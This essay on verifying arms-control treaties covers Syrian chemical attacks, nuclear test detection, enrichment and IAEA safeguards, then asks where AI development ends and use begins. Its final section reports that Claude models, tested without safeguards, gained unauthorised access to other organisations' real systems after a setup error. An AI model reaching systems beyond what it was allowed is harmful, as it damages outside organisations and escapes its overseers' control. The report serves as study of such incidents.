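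Since the 1980s the UN Secretary-General has been able to send experts to investigate reports of chemical or biological attacks. In 1984 a UN team confirmed that Iranian soldiers had been gassed in the war with Iraq, and two years later the Security Council named Iraq as responsible. The most thorough investigation under this arrangement took place in Syria in 2013.

Before dawn on 21 August 2013, rockets hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. Estimates of the number killed range from about 300 to more than 1,400, and many of the dead had no visible wounds. A UN team led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström was already in Damascus, waiting to investigate earlier allegations of chemical weapons use. Four days later, the Syrian government agreed to let the team into Ghouta. The next day a sniper fired on its convoy, but the team went on to begin work under short local ceasefires.

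The team collected several kinds of evidence:

- It interviewed more than fifty survivors, medical workers and rescuers.
- It took blood, urine and hair from 34 survivors with symptoms, and about 85% of the blood samples tested positive for the nerve agent sarin.
- It took 30 samples of soil and other material from the places where people had fallen ill, and most of these also showed sarin.
- It measured the remains of the rockets and, where the impact marks allowed, the direction they had come from.

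On 16 September, 26 days after the attack, the UN published the team's conclusion that there was "clear and convincing evidence" that rockets containing sarin had been used. The different kinds of evidence supported each other because they were unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. A survivor might exaggerate, or someone might move a rocket fragment (the team noted that people had handled some), but neither would put traces of a nerve agent in survivors' blood.

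The team's mandate did not allow it to say who had fired the rockets. Others tried to work this out from the flight directions the team had published. Human Rights Watch plotted them on a map, and the lines met at a Syrian army base, but later analysts calculated that one type of rocket could not have flown that far. A UN human rights commission concluded in 2014 that the attackers had probably had access to the Syrian army's stockpile, but Russia continued to blame the rebels.

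### Who carried out the attacks in Syria?

Chemical attacks in Syria continued for several years, and investigators were gradually allowed to name those responsible. From 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, sent fact-finding teams to establish whether attacks had happened. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint OPCW-UN body to identify the attackers. This body blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two.

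One of the four was a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The investigators judged the town too dangerous to visit, so they worked from samples, videos, witnesses and flight records. The decisive evidence was that impurities in the sarin matched material from the stockpile Syria had handed over three years earlier. Russia disputed the finding and vetoed the joint body's renewal that autumn.

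Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted in 2018 to let the OPCW identify attackers itself. By early 2024, its team had blamed the Syrian air force for five attacks and Islamic State for one. The team did not publish its finding on the April 2018 attack on the town of Douma, which killed 43 people, until January 2023. Two former OPCW inspectors had publicly challenged an earlier report on the same attack, and Syria and Russia used their objections to dismiss both reports.

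The Syrian record closely fits the earlier distinction between detection and attribution. Investigators could show within weeks that someone had used sarin, but identifying who did it took years and involved a dispute over their mandate. Russia, the accused government's ally, never accepted the answer. The dispute continues, and in October 2026 Russia and 17 other states called for a review of the Secretary-General's procedure for investigating attacks, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

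### Yellow rain and other doubtful cases

Use is sometimes harder to establish. In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using poisons made from fungi in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Hmong refugees from Laos had said that people bled, vomited and died after aircraft released a yellow substance, which journalists called "yellow rain". The State Department estimated that such attacks had killed more than 10,000 people.

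The physical evidence was weak. One university laboratory found the toxins in a handful of leaf and blood samples, but British and American government laboratories tested many more samples and could not confirm the result. Under the microscope, the yellow spots proved to be mostly pollen. Meselson and the bee specialist Thomas Seeley argued that they were the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave their nests in large swarms to defecate. In 1984 the two men stood under a shower of these droppings in Thailand. When American officials interviewed refugees again, they found that many had repeated what others had told them.

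A UN team investigated the "yellow rain" charges in 1981 and 1982, but the governments concerned would not let it visit the sites of the alleged attacks. It could only visit refugee camps across the border, and it could neither prove nor dismiss the reports. The American government has never withdrawn the accusation. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reviewed declassified records in 2007 and still thought the refugees' illnesses pointed to some kind of attack. Most scientists who have studied the samples accept that the yellow material was bee droppings.

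The United States accused the Soviet Union of two violations at almost the same time, one of development at Sverdlovsk and one of use in South-East Asia. The first accusation was true and the second probably false, but outsiders in the early 1980s could not have told which was true, and Meselson doubted both. The yellow rain case differs from Ghouta mostly in the access that investigators had. Experts reached the victims at Ghouta within a week and several laboratories agreed on the results, whereas experts never reached the site in Laos, where a harmless event that nobody had considered looked like an attack.

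Secret attacks with germs are even harder to detect because they can pass for natural outbreaks. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill, hoping to keep voters at home in a local election. Public health investigators examined the outbreak carefully and blamed poor hygiene among kitchen staff. Even in an open country with excellent laboratories, the attack came to light only a year later, when the commune's leader fell out with his aides and accused them.

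Detecting use therefore has a strong advantage over detecting development for chemical attacks on a battlefield. The advantage is much smaller for biological weapons, and depends on whether the attacker wants the effects to look natural.

### Why inspectors can check chemical production

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans development, production, possession and use, and unlike the biological treaty it has inspectors. This is partly because measuring quantities is more useful for monitoring chemical weapons. An army needs many tonnes of a chemical agent for it to matter in war, and the agent does not reproduce. If a plant buys a thousand tonnes of an ingredient and can account for only eight hundred, the rest could have gone into weapons. A laboratory can grow more bacteria from a single vial, so inspectors could learn little about what a state could make from the quantity in the freezer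 or a gap in the records.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals that most concern verifiers into three lists, from weapons agents with almost no civilian purpose to substances that ordinary factories use in bulk. Plants that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must declare it, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects a selection of them, usually over two hundred a year. Negotiators working on verification for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) never got this far. A working paper from the BWC Special Conference (1994), where members decided to start negotiating, listed the identity, types and quantities of agents as unresolved technical questions.

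The chemical industry also helped by taking part in trial inspections during the negotiations and having a say in how the rules would protect companies' secrets. Ola Dahlman, who led much of the technical work on verifying the nuclear test ban, writes in the UNIDIR volume that both the chemical and the nuclear treaties had close links to industry, which made it possible to agree on inspections that companies could accept. American drug companies, by contrast, never came to support the biological protocol.

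Inspectors look for the chemicals on the treaty's lists, so they can miss others. Members added the Novichok nerve agents only in 2019, after somebody used one to poison a former Russian spy in England. The treaty forbids any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not, but its routine inspections cannot check intentions. Syrian forces repeatedly dropped chlorine, which is so common in water treatment that inspectors would not have found a cylinder of it suspicious.

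By July 2023 the OPCW had watched eight governments destroy all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. This is its best-known achievement, but counting shells into a furnace is a different task from finding secret work. Littlewood pointed out in 2010 that keeping states disarmed after the last declared weapon is gone is a harder problem than overseeing destruction, and that the biological treaty had faced it from the start.

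### What Syria left out

Dahlman considers it fairly straightforward to verify that a declaration is correct, meaning that the declared material is where the state says it is. He considers it far more difficult to verify that the declaration is complete, meaning that the state has nothing else. The OPCW had a chance to test both in Syria.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in the autumn of 2013, under threat of American air strikes after the chemical attack on Ghouta, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors checked the declared sites during a civil war, and by June 2014 ships had carried the last of the declared chemicals out of the country. The inspections worked well as a check on whether what Syria had declared was accurate.

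Syria's declaration was incomplete, and a special OPCW team began to question Syria about the gaps in 2014, partly because samples from some sites contained traces of agents it had not declared. Syria amended its declaration repeatedly, but the team's list of problems grew to 26, of which 19 were still open in 2024. Inspectors knew for ten years that something was missing but could not find it. The clearest proof before 2024 that Syria had breached the ban on possession came from its use of sarin at Khan Shaykhun, which showed that it had kept some of the agent or could still make it.

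After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than a hundred sites might have been connected to the chemical weapons programme, several times as many as the government had declared. *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that a team the OPCW sent in May 2026 found munitions, related materials and extensive documents. The munitions included rockets of the type that had hit Ghouta.

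In September the OPCW confirmed that Syria's new authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs. According to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026), this was the first such work in the country since 2014. Syria's state news agency reported on the joint effort in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026). It also reported the OPCW director-general's praise in November for Syria's cooperation, in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

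The Chemical Weapons Convention offered a stronger tool, the challenge inspection, which any member could have demanded in Syria. None did in the eleven years between Syria's accession and Assad's fall, and no member had ever demanded one anywhere else. Governments feared that Syria would refuse, or that inspectors would arrive at an empty building and appear to clear it. Inspectors found the hidden weapons after Assad fell, with the support of the new government.

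## Which nuclear activities could be seen from a distance, and which could not?

Some steps in developing a nuclear weapon are almost as easy to detect from a distance as using one. A test explosion shakes the ground or releases radioactive debris into the air, much as an attack would, and instruments on another continent can detect it. By contrast, uranium can be enriched for a bomb for years in a hall the size of a large supermarket without outsiders noticing.

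### Three inspections or seven

A nuclear test in the atmosphere scatters radioactive dust, which aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres downwind. A test deep underground leaves most of the dust in the rock, so a distant observer records only a tremor and has to distinguish it from many thousands of earthquakes a year.

The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, a chapter from an American history of arms control, describes how this difficulty shaped the treaty of 1963. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and designed a system of 160 to 170 staffed posts on land and ten ships. Together with on-site inspections, they expected it to identify explosions as small as one to five kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about fifteen.)

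The American government soon cast doubt on these findings. Data from new underground tests suggested that the smallest explosion the system could distinguish from an earthquake was about twice as large as the scientists had thought. American researchers also calculated that exploding a bomb inside a huge underground cavity, a technique known as decoupling, could weaken the tremor by a factor of 100 or more. Soviet negotiators dismissed all this as an excuse to avoid a treaty.

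Inspectors would need to visit the site of any tremor that might have been a nuclear test, and the United States had at one point asked for 12 to 20 visits a year. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three, apparently believing that an American negotiator had hinted at two to four. President Kennedy replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only number the negotiator had mentioned was eight to ten.

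Kennedy also objected to the three sites where Khrushchev would accept automatic seismic stations, all of which were outside the main earthquake zones. Stations there would pick up more tremors, Kennedy wrote, but would do little to show which ones were earthquakes.

The two sides held ten private meetings in January 1963. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Soviet delegates provided a list of 73 seismic stations on their territory before their government broke off the meetings. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) reproduces a joint letter in which Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that the gap had narrowed by April to three inspections against seven.

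Daley points out that no seismologist had produced either number. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Suppose, as an illustration, that instruments recorded fifty unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union in a year, and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 6% chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and a 14% chance with seven, and neither would deter a determined government. But a weapons programme usually needs a series of tests. If ten of the fifty tremors were tests, three inspections would find at least one about 50% of the time, and seven about 81% of the time. Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors, so their chances would be better.

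Some participants thought five inspections was the obvious compromise, but neither leader felt secure enough at home to propose it. Kennedy faced opposition from the armed forces, the weapons laboratories and Congress. Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his credit with his colleagues by agreeing to three. Agreeing on a number might not have been enough, because the two sides were also far apart on how inspectors would work.

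On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections, saying the West would use them for spying, and proposed a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days. The treaty let both countries continue developing weapons through underground tests, provided no radioactive debris left their territory. It also eased public fear of fallout, which removed much of the pressure for a complete ban. Serious talks on such a ban did not resume for fourteen years.

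By then the American government had decided that it had overrated compulsory inspections, because a state that had carried out a secret test would never let inspectors reach the site, whatever quota it had accepted. The negotiators of the late 1970s therefore agreed that any party could request an inspection and that the party asked could refuse if it gave its reasons, though a refusal would count as evidence. Those talks also failed, and governments did not complete the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty until 1996.

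### How instruments detect a test

Seismologists can now tell most explosions from earthquakes by the shape of the signal. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions and produces strong compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the ground along their direction of travel. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce relatively more shear waves, which move the ground sideways. Analysts compare the strength of the two kinds of wave. They also estimate the depth of the source, because many earthquakes begin deeper than anyone can place a bomb.

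The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs a worldwide network to detect nuclear explosions. The CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map* lists 321 planned stations and 16 planned laboratories in 89 countries. By February 2026, 307 of these 337 facilities were certified and operating (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). Some stations record tremors, and others detect sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air. The rest filter the air for radioactive particles and gases, and only these can prove that an explosion was nuclear.

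North Korea's nuclear tests have been the network's main trial. The country has never signed the treaty, and the network detected all six of its tests between 2006 and 2017. The CTBTO reports that 22 stations recorded the first test, 61 the second and 96 the third. The number rose partly because the organisation was still adding stations. More than 100 facilities detected the last test, which was also the largest.

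The radioactive evidence was less dependable. Two weeks after the 2006 test, a station in northern Canada detected xenon, a gas that nuclear explosions produce and that can seep out through cracks in the rock. No station found any after the 2009 test. In 2013 stations in Japan and Russia detected it, but only well after the explosion. North Korea announced every test, so nobody needed the gas to prove that the explosions were nuclear, but a government that denied testing could have claimed that the 2009 tremor came from ordinary explosives.

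The network also helps dispel false alarms. After two tremors in northern Iran in late 2024, rumours spread on social media that Iran had tested a bomb. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported in April 2026 that Floyd had rejected the claim.

### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

North Korea made no known attempt to muffle its tests, but a state that wanted to hide one would probably try to. The network's designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton. The CTBTO's *The longest nuclear test-free period since 1945* (2026) puts the current threshold at about half that and attributes the improvement to better technology. Detecting even smaller explosions with the same approach would require many more stations or much more powerful analysis.

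In February 2026 the American government accused China of setting off a nuclear explosion below that level at Lop Nur, its old test site, on 22 June 2020, and of using decoupling to hide it. The evidence it published was a magnitude 2.75 tremor that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded from about 450 miles away. China called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted an excuse to resume its own tests.

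Independent seismologists could not determine whether the signal came from an explosion. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found strong compressional waves in it, as expected from an explosion. But a natural earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it. The CTBTO's network had registered two events twelve seconds apart, both far too weak for it to identify a cause.

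In *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026), NORSAR's head of seismology says a nuclear explosion that caused the tremor would have been equivalent to perhaps tens of tonnes of TNT if the bomb had been packed tightly in rock, but hundreds of tonnes or even a kiloton if it had gone off in a large cavity. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the best muffling on record, in a salt dome, reduced a test's apparent size by a factor of 70. In hard rock like that at Lop Nur, a National Academies panel in 2012 expected a factor of only 20 to 40, which would make a 500-tonne explosion look like one of 12 to 25 tonnes.

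Seismologists can detect much smaller explosions, possibly down to a few tonnes, at sites where they have records of earlier tests than they can elsewhere. Lop Nur is such a site, so noticing the tremor there was easier than showing what had caused it. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a US experiment with conventional explosives that should help American analysts recognise muffled nuclear tests.

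An inspection team could drill at Lop Nur and look for a cavity or radioactive traces, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, which requires nine more countries, including China and the United States, to ratify it. Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) that about 250 experts from more than sixty countries were rehearsing an inspection in Namibia in November 2026, with some playing the suspected state.

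How much the gap matters depends on what a state can learn from small tests. The 2012 panel thought that explosions below 100 tonnes could help with safety and simple low-yield weapons, and that explosions between 100 tonnes and a kiloton could help improve more advanced designs. A country with little test data would gain more from small tests than the United States, which has carried out over a thousand tests, compared with China's 45. Even so, it would be hard to test a powerful new weapon in full without the network detecting it.

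### Bombs that need no test

A state can also skip testing. The Hiroshima bomb was a simple "gun-type" design, which fires one piece of uranium into another, and its makers were confident enough to use it untested. The test in New Mexico three weeks earlier was of a different design. The New Atlantis' *Test Ban Treaty, Take Two* (2009), an essay by the former American official Christopher Ford, uses this example to argue that even a perfectly verified test ban would not stop weapons development. Ford adds that a state can copy a design somebody else has tested. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, for example, sold Libya a Chinese design.

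In South Africa, test preparations were visible from a distance, but bomb-building was not. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed preparations for an underground test in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union alerted the United States, and South Africa abandoned the site under pressure from several governments. It then built six gun-type bombs without testing any. Other countries suspected this but had no confirmation until 1993, when South Africa's president announced that it had already dismantled the bombs.

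The hard part of making a gun-type bomb is obtaining the uranium, so verifiers have to detect enrichment to stop such a programme.

### How much electricity does enrichment use?

Uranium has two main isotopes, varieties whose atoms differ in weight. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, the lighter isotope, which sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Weapons designers prefer uranium that is about 90% uranium-235. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically, so a plant has to separate them by their small difference in weight.

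Gaseous diffusion, the main method of enriching uranium for much of the Cold War, pumps a uranium gas through porous barriers, which lighter molecules pass through slightly faster. The gain at each barrier is so small that a plant needs thousands of them, and it has to recompress the gas after each one. A centrifuge uses far less energy. It spins the gas in a fast rotor so that the heavier molecules collect near the wall.

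Engineers measure the sorting in separative work units. The number depends on the mass of the natural uranium going in (F), the enriched product (P) and the depleted waste (W), and on the fraction of uranium-235 in each (f, p and w):

separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x)), and the masses are in kilograms.

The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one weapon. Baker notes that critics consider this too high, and some think a half or even an eighth of that would be enough. At 90% enrichment, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 means about 28 kilograms of uranium. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, the plant has to process about six tonnes of natural uranium, and the formula gives roughly 5,400 units. The table uses a rounded figure of 5,000, spread over a year.

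| | Gaseous diffusion | Modern centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per unit | 2,400 kWh | 50 kWh |
| Electricity for 5,000 units | 12 million kWh | 250,000 kWh |
| Average power over a year | about 1.4 megawatts | about 30 kilowatts |

The figure for diffusion is consistent with a large French plant at Tricastin, which could produce 10.8 million units a year and used roughly the output of three neighboring nuclear reactors. Modern commercial centrifuges typically use 50 kilowatt-hours per unit. A new nuclear state's centrifuges would probably be less efficient, but even if they used four times as much electricity, its plant would draw only about 115 kilowatts on average.

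Enrichment is the closest precedent for governments that hope to find large AI training runs by their electricity use, and it is only partly encouraging. Thirty kilowatts would supply about two dozen American homes. Even 1.4 megawatts, enough for more than a thousand, would not stand out among ordinary factories. Diffusion plants were conspicuous mainly because the great powers built them to supply hundreds of weapons. In 1958 an analyst working with the CIA found a photograph of the Urals electricity grid's control room in a Soviet magazine, and the agency used it to help estimate how much power was reaching the enrichment plants there. The Soviet Union began to switch to centrifuges in the 1960s, after which power supply was a much poorer guide to how much uranium it was enriching.

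A small diffusion plant could escape notice too. In November 1983 Argentina announced that it had built one at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, which surprised other governments. The plant was meant to produce about 20,000 units of enrichment work a year. At 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit, it would have drawn more than five megawatts on average.

Centrifuges have few other signatures. They run at low pressure, so air leaks in and very little gas leaks out. A plant producing 5,000 separative work units a year gives off little heat and needs no cooling towers. A government can also start with the low-enriched fuel used in power stations, which contains up to about 5% uranium-235. About three-quarters of the separative work for a bomb has already gone into that fuel, perhaps openly and under inspection, so a hidden plant needs to do only the rest.

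### How Iraq hid its enrichment programme

Iraq nearly showed that a state could hide even a very large demand for electricity. After Israel bombed its research reactor in 1981, Iraq began work on electromagnetic separation. In this method, large magnets bend a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms curve more sharply and land in a separate collector. The United States had enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb this way, but later abandoned the method as wasteful and published much of the technology. Western analysts looking for a modern weapons programme did not expect anyone to revive it.

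Iraq's main plant, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, had no security fence and no obvious power supply. Inspectors later learned that buried cables connected the plant to a substation several kilometres away with a capacity of about 150 megawatts. That is about a hundred times the average for diffusion in the table. Satellite images gave analysts no reason to connect this large electricity use with the plant.

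IAEA inspectors had meanwhile been visiting Iraq's declared nuclear research centre about twice a year. Some of the secret work took place in buildings next to those they inspected. Iraq's comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard type for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, was meant only for declared plants. According to Baker, the negotiators of the early 1970s had settled for this because they thought that few states could master the whole process of making nuclear material, that governments would not accept inspectors roaming their territory, and that national intelligence agencies would find any secret plants.

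The agencies missed Iraq's programme, which came to light only after the Gulf War of 1991, when an Iraqi engineer described it to the Americans. That June, inspectors chased a convoy of lorries leaving a military base near Falluja and photographed parts of the programme's magnets while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the programme in July.

Iraq's enrichment magnets at Tarmiya had produced less than a kilogram of slightly enriched uranium, so they were further from success than Baker implies in writing that Iraq had nearly made nuclear weapons. Iraq's quicker route was a crash programme it began after invading Kuwait in August 1990. It planned to turn highly enriched reactor fuel, which the IAEA was already monitoring, into a bomb before the inspectors could stop it. The war ended that plan, and outsiders did not learn about it until 1995.

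### How nuclear inspections changed

Iraq's secret nuclear program led governments to give the IAEA a second task, finding plants that states had not declared. The agency began by using powers it already had. It asked states to report a new nuclear plant when they decided to build it, where previously they could wait until shortly before nuclear material arrived. It also began environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory. Enrichment plants shed microscopic particles of uranium, and the mix of isotopes in a single particle shows how far the uranium has been enriched. These particles give centrifuges a distinctive signature, but inspectors have to be inside the building to detect it.

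Other changes needed the consent of each state. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model for an Additional Protocol, which widens both what a state must declare and where inspectors may go. States that accept it have to report:

- factories that make centrifuges and other enrichment equipment;
- nuclear research that involves no nuclear material;
- uranium mines;
- the other buildings on a nuclear site.

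Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice or less. They can also ask to take samples almost anywhere else in the country, although a state that can't provide access may try to satisfy them by other means.

Under the Additional Protocol, a state that hides a centrifuge plant must also hide the factory that supplies it, or explain to inspectors where the factory's output goes. But no state has to accept the protocol, and many have not.

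### Natanz and Fordow

Iran had only the older type of agreement when it began building an enrichment plant near the town of Natanz. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced at a press conference in Washington that Iran had a secret nuclear site near Natanz. The group thought the site was for making reactor fuel. Independent analysts then bought satellite pictures and concluded that it was an enrichment plant, with large halls that Iran was burying underground. American officials said they had already been watching the site.

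Inspectors first entered Natanz in February 2003 and found more than a hundred centrifuges in a pilot plant and room for some 50,000 underground. Iran said it had done nothing wrong, because under its agreement it did not have to declare the plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA's wipe samples caused Iran more trouble because they picked up particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran said it had never made. Iran said the particles came from second-hand parts bought abroad, and tests on Pakistani components later supported much of this explanation. Iran delayed sampling at a workshop in Tehran and renovated the building first, but inspectors still found particles there.

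The second plant, Fordow, was inside a mountain near the city of Qom and had space for about 3,000 centrifuges. That was far too few to fuel a power station, but enough to be useful for weapons. American, British and French intelligence agencies had followed its construction for several years. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009, probably because it had learned that the agencies knew. Four days later, the leaders of the three countries announced it publicly. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2006, after following it voluntarily since 2003.

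No one outside government found the plant at Natanz or Fordow by its electricity use, and the IAEA did not find either by itself. The digging at Natanz and the tunnelling at Fordow were visible from above, but so are thousands of other construction projects, so satellites became useful once somebody knew where to point them.

Enriched uranium is even harder to see from a distance than the plant that produces it. In June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA. It would fit in a few dozen cylinders the size of a diver's air tank. Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's nuclear sites, Iran restricted inspectors' access, and for months the inspectors could not establish where the uranium was.

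A state has to make plutonium, the other material for bombs, in a reactor. Reactors seem easier to monitor because they give off a great deal of heat, but Syria disguised one in its eastern desert by building it inside a plain, box-shaped building, with underground pipes to carry water from the Euphrates. Israel obtained photographs taken inside the building and bombed it in 2007. The IAEA concluded several years later that it had "very likely" been a reactor, partly because Syria had bought barite, a mineral that can serve as radiation shielding. Syria said the barite was for hospitals, but the shipping documents gave a different purpose, and Syria cancelled the remaining deliveries after the bombing.

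### The record of nuclear verification

Baker reviewed how often nuclear verification had failed and found no known major failures in the strongest system of each type. These systems were IAEA inspections under the Additional Protocol, the mutual inspections of the American and Russian missile treaties, and the network for detecting nuclear tests. Their weaker predecessors did worse. The IAEA missed secret nuclear facilities that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built while they had only comprehensive safeguards agreements.

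The older system did the narrower job it was designed for well. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a weapon's worth of material from a plant under these agreements, although Iraq came close to being an exception when it prepared to do so in its crash programme. He also notes that no state has built a nuclear weapon while party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although seven tried. Wars, air strikes and changes of government are part of the reason.

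The good record of the strongest verification systems rests on very few attempts to cheat. Baker found one serious accusation of secret cheating under the missile treaties with extensive inspections. The United States made it 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, charging that Russia had tested a banned missile. Under the Additional Protocol, he found one state that appeared to be pursuing a weapon, Iran, and inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites there. A fairly poor system could have a record this good. If a system caught three violators out of three, its true chance of catching each one could still be as low as 37%, because at that rate it would catch all three about one time in twenty.

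Some violations may also remain undiscovered. Baker thinks there are probably few, because a state that builds a bomb for deterrence or prestige has reason to let others know, and new governments sometimes reveal what old ones hid. This argument is stronger for finished weapons than for programmes that stopped halfway.

For 2021, the IAEA had not finished assessing whether 60 of the 132 states with both types of agreement in force had undeclared nuclear activity. The agency has a thorough routine for checking declared plants, and aims for at least a 90% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. Baker found no comparable routine for discovering hidden plants. To find those, the agency still relies mainly on tips from national intelligence services. Its inspectors can then visit the site and produce evidence that other governments are more likely to believe.

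## Where does AI development end and use begin, and can a banned use be detected?

Enriching uranium is clearly different from dropping a bomb, so nuclear treaties have seldom had to define where development ends. AI models move back and forth between development and use. A developer may train a model, run it to produce more training data, train it again, and use it internally before selling it. The developer may also already be using the model to help build the next one. An agreement that banned only development, or only use, would have to classify each of these steps as one or the other.

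### From pretraining to hostile use

Training usually begins with pretraining. The developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, and a program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it consists of, to make it better at predicting what comes next. Nobody is using the model yet, so pretraining counts as development on any definition.

Later training relies heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, several times. A grader, often another program, scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The unfinished model produces these attempts with the same kind of computation that a finished model uses for inference.

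A rough calculation shows how much of the work this can be. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from one takes about six. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes eight answers to a problem, each 2,000 tokens long:

producing the answers = 16,000 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

learning from all eight = 16,000 × 6 × 10¹¹ = 9.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

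Producing the answers is then a quarter of the total. If the developer trains the model on only the best two answers, the share rises to 57%. An observer who finds that a data centre is mostly producing text therefore cannot rule out that someone is training a model there.

Developers test their models during and after training. This testing is part of development, as it is for weapons, even though it involves running the model. Most people would describe the steps after testing as use.

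| Step | Development or use? | What outsiders might see |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Development | A large data centre and its power supply |
| Reinforcement learning | Development, though much of the computing consists of running the model | The same |
| Testing | Development | Nothing, unless the test harms somebody |
| Work inside the developer or a ministry | Use, and also development if the work is AI research | Very little |
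| Public release | Use | The product |
| Hostile use, such as a computer intrusion or a military strike | Use | The damage, but often not the model behind it |

Computing doesn't divide cleanly into development and use. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies publish audited figures on how they use their chips. One of their categories, internal inference, covers tests, employees' coding assistants and the output that models produce during reinforcement learning. In each case, the company runs a model for itself, and only the purpose differs.

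### When a model works on its successor

Unlike a missile, an AI model can help develop its successor. It can write the code for an experiment, run it, produce training data and grade the next model's answers. A researcher who gives it such a task is both using one model and developing another. A ban on use or a ban on all AI development would cover the task. A ban only on training runs above a compute threshold would not, at least until somebody used the results in such a run.

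Dean and Larsen count computing as capabilities work if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also makes AI safer. This includes experiments on algorithms, the production and filtering of data, the training of more capable models and any internal inference that supports this work. They concede that they have no crisp definition and that there are many borderline cases. Their main concern is that a company shouldn't be able to make large gains in capability with computing it has labelled as something else.

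That is a sensible test for a boundary, but it could also restrict safety research, just as banning all motorised vehicles to stop tank production would have restricted civilian ones. A researcher looking for ways to make a model follow instructions more reliably may be doing safety work, and the same discovery may make the model better at its tasks. Under a rule this broad, her experiments would count towards the company's limit.

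Serving customers also makes use harder to separate from development, because a company can train its next model on what the current one writes for them. In a made-up example from Dean and Larsen, a company spends 21% of its computing on serving customers, and about a tenth of that computing produces material it later trains on.

A company can also have AI research done outside its own premises. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, considers rules that would make a company wait before using a new model internally. The company might have a publicly released model do AI research elsewhere and bring the results back, or it might use a competitor's model. A verifier who watched only the company's internal work would miss both. Restricting AI research by AI therefore requires monitoring a kind of use, even if the agreement describes the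 restriction as a limit on development.

### When testing does the harm

Weapons tests have harmed outsiders too, for example through nuclear fallout. The AI equivalent of fallout is a model that reaches a system outside the laboratory during testing.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic, the American company that makes the models, was testing how well they could break into computers. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error gave the models a real connection. One of the models was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

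The models ran without the safeguards against computer crime that Anthropic builds into its released products. This is standard practice, because such tests are meant to find the worst a model can do. It also means that testing a model can be more dangerous than selling it to the public.

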